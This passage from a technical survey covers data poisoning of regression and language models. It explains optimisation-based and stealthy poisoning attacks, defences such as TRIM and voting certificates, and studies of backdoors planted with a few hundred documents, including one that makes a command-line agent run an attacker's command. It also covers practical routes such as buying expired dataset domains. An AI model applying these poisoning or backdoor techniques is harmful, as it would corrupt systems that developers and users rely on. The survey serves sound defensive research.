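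Subsampling also requires that the adversary not know in advance which points the learner will select. An adversary with a budget of 1% of a million points can replace 10,000 of them, so if it knew which 1,000 the learner would select, it could replace them all. The selection is easier to keep secret than the data, since the learner can choose at random after the adversary has finished corrupting the data.

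### Voting over many small samples

On average, a subsample has the same fraction of corrupted points as the pool it is drawn from, so subsampling only helps if the algorithm already withstands oblivious corruption. Related methods train many models on different parts of the data and take a vote, and their guarantees don't require the individual models to be robust.

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a version in 2020 that uses a fixed rule, such as a hash of the data point, to assign each training point to one group. The learner trains one model per group, and for each new input it returns the class with the most votes. Adding or deleting one training point changes one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 700 of 1,000 models vote for one class and 200 for the runner-up. Each changed vote closes the gap by at most two, so up to 249 additions or deletions cannot change the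 prediction. Replacing a point can affect two groups, so the guarantee covers only up to 124 replacements.

This certificate holds whatever the adversary knows, including the data, the hash and the input on which it wants the model to fail. It shows that a limited amount of poisoning didn't change an individual prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

The number 249 also depends on the number of groups, not on the number of training points. With 50,000 training points it is 0.5% of the data, and with five million it is 0.005%. Using more groups raises the number, but each model then learns from less data and the votes become less decisive.

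Bagging, an older method, trains each model on points drawn at random from the whole training set. Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong analysed its resistance to poisoning in the same year. In a simple version of the argument, the adversary can influence a model only if that model's sample contains a corrupted point. If each model uses 100 draws and the adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the data, a sample contains no corrupted points with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰. At ε = 0.1% this is about 90%, so the adversary can influence at most about 10% of the votes.

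If the leading class has 70% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the prediction stands as long as the adversary influences less than 25% of the votes. That allows ε up to about 0.29%, or 143 of 50,000 points. Training on every possible random sample is infeasible, so a practical certificate estimates the vote shares from a finite number of models and holds only with high probability.

The argument assumes that the adversary doesn't know the random draws. With 1,000 models of 100 draws each, a training point appears in two models on average, but a few dozen appear in eight or more. An adversary who knew the draws could affect 250 models by corrupting roughly 30 to 35 of these points, fewer than the 143 corrupted points the certificate allows. The fixed partition avoids this weakness because each point affects only one model's vote.

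Both certificates cover only a small number of corrupted points. When ε is 10%, a sample of 100 points has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being clean, so nearly every model in the vote is trained on corrupted data. At such corruption levels, the learner again needs an algorithm that is itself robust.

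## Poisoning attacks on linear regression and trimmed-loss defences

Security researchers have complemented worst-case proofs by building attacks on regression and measuring the damage on real datasets. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presented the first systematic study of such attacks on linear regression. Its adversary adds points to the training data, choosing both covariates and responses within the range of the clean data. In its strongest form, the adversary sees the clean data before choosing its points, which makes it an adaptive adding adversary.

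### Choosing poison by optimisation

The attack is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The attacker looks for the added points D′ that

maximise the error of β(D′) on clean data,

where β(D′) minimises the training loss on the clean and added points together.

The inner problem is the learner's ordinary fit, and the attacker has to predict how that fit will change with each candidate D′. Jagielski and colleagues do this with gradients. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the fitted coefficients. If a poison point moves slightly, the coefficients must change to keep the gradient at zero, and this condition gives a linear system that the attacker can solve for the change. The attacker then moves the point in the direction that raises the error fastest, refits, and continues with the next point until the error stops growing.

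The gradient with respect to a poison point's response is proportional to the gap between the poisoned line and the clean line at that point's covariates. If the poison has already pulled the line down there, the attack lowers the response further.

The five points from the start of the report, with x from 1 to 5, make a small example. Their least-squares slope is 1.97. Suppose the attacker may add one point with x between 0 and 5 and y between 0 and 10. The slope becomes

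(108.2 + xy)/(55 + x²).

The most harmful choice is x = 5, y = 0, which lowers the slope to 1.35 and raises the mean squared error on the clean points from 0.07 to 4.2. Gradient ascent can miss this point, depending on where it starts. From x = 2, y = 9, it stops at x = 2.3, y = 10, where the slope is 2.18 and the error is only 0.55. Jagielski and colleagues start from randomly chosen training points and usually move the response to the opposite end of its range.

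They also tested a faster attack that needs no gradients. It draws points from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the data, moves each feature to the nearest end of its range, and sets the response to whichever extreme is further from the model's prediction.

### Measured damage

The experiments used 1,400 records from each of three datasets: doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. A third of the records formed the training set, and the attacker controlled between 4% and 20% of it. The optimised attack raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 155.7.

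On house prices with the Lasso, the optimised attack raised the mean squared error to 0.369, with responses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A typical prediction was off by about 60% of the price range. The attack adapted from earlier work on classification, which changes only the covariates, reached 0.054 at a poisoning rate of 20%. On loans, the optimised attack reached 0.038 and the older one 0.027. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan data fit a line poorly even before poisoning, so poison points cannot lie as far from the rest.

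For half of the patients, poisoning 20% of the warfarin data changed the Lasso's predicted dose by at least 139%, and poisoning 8% changed it by at least 75%.

These models minimise squared error, so a single bad response can ruin the fit, and large damage is unsurprising. Smaller amounts of poison also matter in practice. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, note that 59 contributors assembled the warfarin dataset, so the average contributor supplied 1.7% of it. Adding 2% poison raised the median absolute error across seven kinds of model by 29%, and about a fifth fewer patients received a predicted dose within 20% of the correct one. Across 26 datasets, 4% poison doubled the mean squared error of most models.

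Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, report an attack that causes larger errors than the 2018 attack at the same poisoning rate, for example 0.16 against 0.04 for least squares on bike-rental data. But their attack maximises the loss over the whole training set, including the poison. A poison point far from every line raises this loss even if it barely changes predictions for clean data, so the figures overstate the improvement.

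### How much the attacker gains from the training data

Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker that never sees the training data. It collects a substitute sample from the same source, optimises its poison against that sample, and adds the result to the real training set. This attacker is sample-oblivious because its points depend on the distribution but not on the sample it corrupts. The table gives the error it caused divided by the error the informed attacker caused.

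| Dataset | Optimised attack, Lasso | Optimised attack, ridge regression | Gaussian attack, Lasso | Gaussian attack, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| House prices | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The uninformed attacker did more damage in seven of the twelve comparisons. An informed attacker could always copy the uninformed one, so ratios above 1 mean that the informed attack did not find the best poison, or that results from five runs vary a good deal by chance. The experiment therefore gives no upper limit on how much seeing the data can help an attacker, but it does show that this kind of attack works well without seeing the data.

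This is plausible in theory because least squares depends on the data only through averages of products, such as x times y. In a large sample these averages are close to their expected values, so an attacker can estimate them from any other large sample from the same distribution. The two extreme ratios, 1.78 and 0.48, come from the house-price data, which has 275 features and fewer than 500 training records, so its averages can be far from their expected values.

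Müller and colleagues go further and assume that the attacker doesn't know which type of model the victim trains. Their attack starts from a substitute sample. It takes the records whose responses are closest to either end of the allowed range, keeps their covariates, and sets each response to the opposite end. They measured all the damage, including the 29% on warfarin, with an attacker who had no access to the training data.

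The sample did matter in the Lasso attack of Deng and colleagues, because that attacker had to find the most vulnerable feature. An attacker who only wants bad predictions does not need to find such a feature.

### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM. Suppose the training set has n clean points and m < n poison points, and the learner knows m.

TRIM is iterative hard thresholding with a random start and an optional penalty on the coefficients. It fits the model to n randomly chosen points, then repeatedly keeps the n points with the smallest residuals and refits to them.

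Suppose we run it on the five points plus the worst poison point, x = 5, y = 0, and the random start leaves out the clean point at x = 5. The first fit then has slope 1.10.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 (poison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Residual at slope 1.10 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | −5.5 |
| Residual at slope 1.97 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −9.8 |

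The poison point has the largest residual, so TRIM drops it and restores the clean one. The new slope is 1.97, the poison point is now even further from the line, and the procedure stops.

The theory of hard thresholding assumes clean covariates, whereas TRIM has to cope with invented ones.

### What TRIM guarantees

The guarantee applies to the joint choice of n points and coefficients with the smallest total loss. For least squares, the proof is short. The n clean points with their own best fit are one candidate, so the minimiser's total squared residual is no larger than theirs. At least n − m of the points it selects are clean, so its mean squared error on those points is at most n/(n − m) times the clean fit's mean squared error on all n clean points. With one poison point for every five clean ones, this factor is 1.25.

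No assumption about the distribution of the data enters the proof. But the guarantee has two gaps.

The guarantee does not cover the other m clean points. Suppose again that five of 200,000 flats have a roof terrace, and that an attacker adds five more flats with terraces. The rents of the added flats follow the true model exactly, except that a terrace lowers the rent by 1,000. TRIM must discard five points. The added flats have no noise and the real terrace flats do, so TRIM gets the smallest total loss by discarding the real ones. The error on the remaining clean flats is then small, as guaranteed, but the estimated effect of a terrace is wrong by about 1,000. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on a large subset of clean points is close to the error on all of them. That holds for a random subset, but here the attacker influences which points are missing.

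Liu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, had studied this problem for covariates that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Their method recovers the subspace and then runs a trimmed regression inside it. They show exactly when recovery is possible without noise. Suppose 1,000 clean rows span ten dimensions, but 950 of them fit into nine. Then 50 poison rows can defeat every method, because together with the 950 they span a false ten-dimensional subspace that contains as many points as the true one. With noisy responses, their bound on the squared prediction error is at least 16σ² times a logarithmic factor, however large the sample. The method as analysed also searches over subsets of the data.

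The other gap is that TRIM, like hard thresholding, can stop at a suboptimal fit, as Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge.

### Points with extreme covariates

TRIM is more likely to stop at such a bad fit when the adversary can invent covariates. If the poison point in the example moves from x = 5 to x = 20, still with y = 0, least squares on all six points gives a slope of 0.24, and the clean point at x = 5 has the largest residual. TRIM drops that point, refits, gets a slope of 0.14 and stops, because the poison point is now close to the line. Five of the six possible starts end this way, with a worse slope than no defence would give. The correct fit has a total squared residual of 0.4, compared with 114 for this one, but TRIM reaches it only if the random start omits the poison point.

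Points like this have high leverage, meaning their covariates are so unusual that the fitted line passes near them whatever their response. Limits on each feature rule out x = 20 here, but they help less when there are many features, because a point's values can each be ordinary while their combination is very unusual.

The Huber loss has the same weakness. It limits the influence of a large residual, but a point's pull on the coefficients is also proportional to its covariates. Jagielski and colleagues found that Huber regression could be worse than no defence, with 3.28 times the error of undefended ridge regression in one case. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* 

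(2020) likewise reports that robust regression fails against targeted attacks on datasets with many dimensions.

The attack of Müller and colleagues, by contrast, barely increased the error of Huber regression. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, its absolute error rose from 8.40 to 8.46, while that of ridge regression rose from 8.49 to 10.99. This is probably because the attack keeps the covariates of real patients and corrupts only the responses, which is the setting where the Huber loss has its guarantees.

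In the 2018 experiments, TRIM did much better than these examples suggest. Its error stayed within 1% of the clean model's for both ridge regression and the Lasso, and in one comparison Huber regression had 1,295 times the error of TRIM. It typically took 0.02 seconds. But Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poison points and optimised the poison against an undefended model, so the attacker did not try to keep residuals small. Later work has relaxed both conditions.

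### An unknown poisoning rate

Guessing m too low leaves poisoned points in the data, while guessing too high removes clean points, often the most informative ones. Müller and colleagues poisoned 4% of each of three datasets and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10%. Test error was lowest at the correct guess and rose on either side of it.

Their version, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of increasing guesses for the amount of poison and records the training loss for each. While poison remains, each increase removes points with huge residuals and the loss falls steeply, then it falls slowly once only clean points are left. iTrim chooses the first guess after which the loss changes by less than a small threshold. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, it reduced the median error to 8.51, compared with 8.49 without poison. The method needs a visible kink in the loss, which poison with small residuals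 would not produce.

Wen and colleagues' defence, Proda, replaces the single random start with many. It draws small groups of points, fits a line to each, collects the n points nearest to each line, refits, and keeps the fit with the lowest error. It draws enough groups that at least one is almost certain to be clean, and the number needed grows exponentially with the group size. At a poisoning rate of 20%, groups of six require about 38 draws and groups of 50 about 807,000. A group needs more points than there are features, so the warfarin data, with 167 features, would require about 2 × 10¹⁷ draws. Wen and colleagues tested Proda with three to eight features.

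They recommend assuming a poisoning rate of 20% when the true rate is unknown. On house prices, assuming 10% when the true rate was 20% gave an error of 0.075, compared with 0.03 for clean data, while overestimating the rate did not seem to increase the error. The evidence about overestimating is weak, because they measured the error on the points that the defence kept. That error falls whenever a defence discards points that fit poorly, whether or not its predictions improve.

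Wen and colleagues also object that TRIM could take exponential time, because it might visit every subset of the data before stopping. No known dataset makes it do so, and Jagielski and colleagues saw it stop within a few dozen rounds.

### Poison with small residuals

An attacker who expects trimming can keep its points close to the clean data. Suppose there is one standard Gaussian covariate x, no intercept, noise with standard deviation σ and ε = 0.1. The attacker draws its covariates from the same Gaussian and places its responses σ above the true line where x is positive and σ below it where x is negative. The least-squares slope is then off by 0.1 · 0.80σ = 0.08σ.

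Even when given the right number of points to discard, TRIM removes the tenth of the data with the largest residuals, all of which are clean points more than about 1.6σ from the line. Once the line is tilted, the clean points furthest from it are mostly the ones that would pull it back. Removing them tilts the line further, and TRIM settles at an error of about 0.14σ, nearly twice that of plain least squares. Both errors are below 0.18σ, the floor for Huber contamination at this ε, but no defence can guarantee an error below that floor against every attacker of this strength.

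Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, measured this effect on real data. Their attacker solves the same two-level problem with an added term for the risk of detection, which is lowest when the poison points lie one residual standard deviation above or below the clean line. The attacker knows the training data but not the defence. When the attacker put most of the weight on stealth, TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER (a filter for unusual gradients) generally left the model with a larger error than no defence on four datasets. Stealth also limited the damage, since the error without a defence fell as the poison moved closer to the clean data.

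They consider large poisoning rates realistic because sensors often come from a few suppliers and share the same flaws, so compromising many takes little more effort than compromising one. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to fail at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned points. At that rate, the poisoned points had pulled the fitted line so close to them that the clean points had larger residuals.

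Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian regression, which gives a standard deviation for every prediction, and discards points more than a fixed number of these standard deviations from the prediction. Poison increases the estimated noise, which widens the band of accepted points, so fewer clean points are discarded. The learner does not have to guess the poisoning rate. BayesClean did better than most other defences once poison made up more than 20% to 30% of the data. A band wide enough to keep most clean points will also keep poison one standard deviation from the line, so for such points BayesClean's advantage over TRIM probably comes from discarding less clean data.

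In some applications, the poison points have correct responses. Some databases use regression to predict where a key sits in a sorted list, so the response is the key's position. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies attackers who insert extra keys next to legitimate ones. Every inserted key has its correct position, but it moves all larger keys up by one, which makes the relation between key and position harder to fit with a line. The attacks made lookups take up to 1.6 times as long. Huber regression and similar methods can do little against them, because none of the inserted keys is an outlier. The paper derives an upper bound on the damage, which the owner of a database can compute faster than an attacker can run the greedy attack.

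## Which real poisoning settings are oblivious

The attackers in these experiments matched their responses to particular covariates, so the theorems about oblivious noise do not cover them. The theorems cover other settings when the corruption could not depend on the covariates and the corrupter, if there was one, did not know the particular training sample. Only then can regression tolerate errors in most of the responses.

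Dependence on the covariates is usually the more damaging of the two, since it lets even an adversary who never sees the sample make the corrupted points follow a second regression line. For small ε, however, a consistent estimator can still exist if the errors' values depend on x but their frequency is the same at every x, so the next thing to check is whether the frequency also depends on x.

### Faults without an attacker

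Interference that adds to a sensor's signal is the clearest case of oblivious noise, because its source is unrelated to the quantity the sensor measures. The dead pixels mentioned earlier fit less well, because the error of a pixel that always reads zero depends on the true value.

A sensor that saturates is worse. Suppose the covariate is standard Gaussian, the true slope is 2, there is no other noise, and the sensor records any response beyond ±1 as ±1. Every response with |x| > 0.5 is then wrong, which is 62% of them, and every wrong ratio y/x is too small. As the sample grows, the median ratio converges to about 1.48. If the same errors were shuffled at random among the observations, it would converge to 2. An analyst who knows the sensor's range doesn't need a robust estimator, though, because the readings left after dropping those at ±1 lie exactly on the line.

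Transmission errors are oblivious when the channel adds something to the signal, but not when it alters digits. Suppose a device sends each response as an eight-digit binary number from 0 to 255, and the channel flips the leading digit. A reading of 200 arrives as 72, and a reading of 50 as 178. High readings fall and low ones rise, so the errors pull the slope down if the response increases with x. A typist who puts a decimal point one place too far to the right also makes an error that depends on the response, equal to nine times its true value. If such errors are equally frequent at every x, they fit the model in which a consistent estimator exists for small ε, but not the theorems that allow a corrupted majority.

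Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are common, involves no fault and is oblivious if its distribution is the same for every x. But its spread often grows with the covariates, as when the rents of large flats vary more than those of small ones. The theorem of d'Orsi and colleagues for fixed designs allows such differences in spread, though its symmetry condition fails if the extreme rents of large flats are nearly all above the regression line.

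### Labellers and users

Human labellers are given x to label, so their errors can always depend on it. Even a labeller who answers at random without reading x makes errors that depend on it, as a stuck sensor does. Honest labellers also make more mistakes on hard items, so the frequency of their errors depends on x.

An organiser can limit this dependence by assigning items at random. If one of ten labellers is malicious and receives a random tenth of the items, the chance of a bad label is at most 10% at every x, whatever that labeller does. This is close to the model with errors from Q_x. If labellers pick their own items, the malicious one can take the tenth that matters most, and no estimator is consistent. The regression results assume Gaussian covariates and a numerical response, so they suggest, but don't guarantee, that random assignment helps in other labelling tasks.

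A labeller normally sees only one batch of the training set. It is unclear how often attackers could get such a job. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers of language models often buy fine-tuning data, the examples that adapt a trained model to its final use, from outside contractors. An attacker could infiltrate these firms, but Souly and colleagues add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web.

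Users who supply feedback have more freedom than labellers because they often write the request as well as the rating, which lets them choose the covariates. They do not see what other users contribute, so their setting is Huber contamination unless the developer updates the model often enough for users to learn from its changing behaviour. Such frequent updates move the setting towards malicious noise, where the adversary knows the earlier examples.

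### Web pages published before the crawl

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. That text corresponds to the covariates and the next token to the response. Someone who publishes a web page hoping that a crawler will collect it writes both, so the corruption can depend on the covariates in any way they choose, which makes this setting very different from oblivious noise. The setting is still sample-oblivious, because the person does not know which other pages the developer will use.

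Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) state the same assumptions explicitly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their attacker can add documents amounting to at most 0.1% of the training text, knows neither the model's design nor the mixture of clean data, and can't control where the documents land. This is Huber contamination, except that a single attacker can coordinate the documents, for example to cover many topics evenly, whereas independent draws would cover them only roughly evenly. The oblivious model of Canonne and colleagues allows this coordination.

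Someone who publishes a web page cannot delete anyone else's text. In Gaussian mean estimation, this restriction helps fast algorithms only because the shape of the clean distribution is known, and a developer does not know that shape for web text.

### Lists of links and predictable snapshots

Some ways of distributing datasets let the attacker know the sample. Large collections of captioned images often consist of a list of links, and every user downloads the images afresh. The content behind a link can change after the maintainers have checked it, because domain names expire and whoever buys one controls every image the list links to on that domain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that for $60 a year an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

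This attacker reads the list before acting, so the setting is sample-adaptive. The attacker can replace an image but not its caption, so the covariates change and the response stays fixed, the reverse of response-only corruption in the regression models. The fixed captions did little to protect the model. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of the data. They selected suitable captions from those whose images they could have replaced, then altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The trained model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases, and attempts to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture succeeded in more than 90%.

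They also looked for real attacks of this kind in a collection of 3.3 million images whose originals they had kept. Only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file that the maintainers publish with the list so that users can discard any file that no longer matches. Six datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three newer datasets in their survey were released without hashes even after the first version of the paper appeared. The check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their originals exactly, because websites resize and re-encode pictures.

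A hash prevents an attacker from using knowledge of the list, so the attacker is in the same position as someone who publishes a page before a crawl. It does not remove poison that was already behind a link when the maintainers first visited it.

Wikipedia forbids crawlers and publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia on a regular schedule. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is present when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could predict when each article would be copied might get edits into 6.5% of the English articles, and into a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits to test this, and they expect editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

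Here the attacker knows the current text of each article as well as the schedule. Canonne and colleagues suggest keeping the data secret as a partial defence, which a public encyclopedia can't do, but Wikipedia could keep secret when each article is copied. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a randomly timed edit, if vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either measure.

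### A fixed number of documents

All the theory so far measures corruption as a share of the data. For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them saw about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount of text per parameter. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case producing gibberish.

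The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

Under the theory, such small shares should not greatly increase the error on data that resemble the clean data. In regression with 100 covariates and 100 million observations, it takes on the order of 100,000 outliers to worsen this error by more than a constant factor. The guarantee does not cover backdoors, because they affect predictions only on inputs that the clean data do not contain.

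A linear model can represent the trigger with a covariate t that equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In the clean data t is always 0, so the poisoned observations alone determine its coefficient. Every observation with t = 1 is poisoned, however large n is. This is an extreme case of the roof terraces example, and the conditions that make regression robust exclude it.

The same model shows why the number of poisoned documents could matter. Suppose each poisoned document closes 1% of the remaining gap between the coefficient of t and the attacker's target, and clean documents leave the coefficient alone. The coefficient then covers 63% of the distance after 100 poisoned documents, 92% after 250 and more than 99% after 500, regardless of how many clean documents lie between them. The 1% figure is arbitrary. Clean training also does interfere in a neural network, because the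 same parameters serve many inputs. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean data, another backdoor that switched the output to German slowly weakened.

By this reasoning, if the trigger also occurs in ordinary text, the number of poisoned documents should have to grow with the dataset, because the number of clean examples containing the trigger grows too. None of these experiments isolates that case.

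*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The threshold is therefore not always 250 examples. It varies with the behaviour and the training method, and this study required the backdoor to work at least 90% of the time. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much narrower range than in the work of Souly and colleagues.

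Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product, which Souly and colleagues had not done. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them in several clean stages to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor made the model run a command chosen by the attacker. With a trigger that could occur naturally in file names, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 13% of the test prompts at the smallest size, 52% at the middle size and 93% at the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

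These results show that larger models are more susceptible, but not whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters, because all three models were trained on the same text. Hu and colleagues also lowered the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. The attack's success rate on the largest model stayed above zero.

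Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation. They analyse a classifier with a single nonlinear unit and ask how strong a trigger has to be when only a share ε of one class carries it. If the model's internal features are frozen during training, the required strength grows like 1/√ε. If the features adapt to the data, it grows only like ε^(−1/4), so cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger about 3 times as strong instead of 10 times. This does not fully explain why a fixed number of poisoned samples can be enough. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. The formula would require a trigger 2.2 times as strong, but the trigger stayed the same.

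Poisoning affects a model's average quality as robust statistics would predict. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that for smooth losses the fitted parameters move by order ε, so the loss on clean data rises like ε². This matches the error floor of order σε, since the loss grows with the square of the error. In their training runs the exponent was not a whole number, which they attribute to heavy-tailed data. Either way, a few hundred documents among billions of tokens barely change average performance. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

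A developer therefore learns little from a guarantee that holds for ε up to 1%, because it bounds the wrong error. The voting certificates described earlier suit this threat better, since they are stated in terms of the number of changed points and hold for any input, but they require training hundreds of models. Subsampling also has a different effect when an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. A random third of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents contains about 83 of them, fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. But the developer also loses two thirds of the clean data, and an attacker can respond by publishing three times as many documents.

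### How often independence holds

Diakonikolas and colleagues argue that oblivious contamination has "quite restricted implications in practice" because the errors cannot depend on the covariates. The cases above support this view for deliberate poisoning, since labellers, users, people who write web pages and owners of expired domains can all see the covariates when they choose their corruptions.

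Their judgement is too harsh for measurements designed to keep errors independent of the covariates. In a randomised blind trial, a coin toss decides who receives the treatment, and the staff who record the outcomes do not know the result. Recording slips and unrelated illnesses are then independent of the treatment, and even a dishonest assistant cannot align added errors with it. The assistant could still overwrite outcomes with a constant, which would erase the treatment's effect from those records. Blinding therefore guarantees independence only for errors that are added to the outcome. Encoding a message with a random matrix X, as Candès and Tao propose, gives similar protection against interference added by someone who does not know X.

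Estimation can be much more accurate when the noise is oblivious. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.1, ten Gaussian covariates and a million observations, the best possible error is about 0.0035σ under oblivious noise, ignoring constants, compared with about 0.038σ when the corruption depends on x but occurs at a constant rate.

An analyst can also partly check whether the noise is oblivious. If it is, some choice of coefficients makes the residuals independent of the covariates. In the dataset with 5,000 points on each of two lines, no slope does this. At either line's slope, half of the residuals are zero and the other half are proportional to x. The analyst can therefore reject independence but cannot tell which line is right. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because an adversary can hide errors that depend on x within the ordinary noise.

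The table applies both questions to each setting. The last column assumes a numerical response and Gaussian covariates, as most of the regression theorems do.

| Setting | Does the corrupter know the sample? | Can the corruption follow x? | Closest model | Best that regression theory offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added interference, blinded measurement | No | No | Oblivious noise | Consistent slopes, even if most responses are wrong |
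| Flipped digits, misplaced decimal points | No | In size, not in frequency | Errors from Q_x | Consistency for small ε |
| Saturating sensor | No | In size and frequency | Response corruption at a rate that varies with x | Error of order σε |
| Labellers with randomly assigned items | Own batch | Yes, up to a fixed rate at every x | Roughly errors from Q_x | Consistency for small ε |
| Labellers who choose their items | Own batch | Yes | Response corruption at a rate that varies with x | Error of order σε |
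| Feedback from users | Own contributions | Yes, users often write both parts | Huber contamination, or malicious noise if updates are frequent | Error of order σε |
| Web pages published before a crawl | No | Yes, the author writes both parts | Huber contamination, or the oblivious model of Canonne and colleagues | Error of order σε, but no guarantee for triggers |
| Lists of links without hashes | Yes, the list is public | Yes, but captions are fixed | Strong contamination, limited to links the attacker controls | Error of order σε, but no guarantee for triggers |
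| Snapshots at predictable times | Yes, the text and schedule are public | Yes | Strong contamination, limited to edits that survive until the copy | Error of order σε, but no guarantee for triggers |
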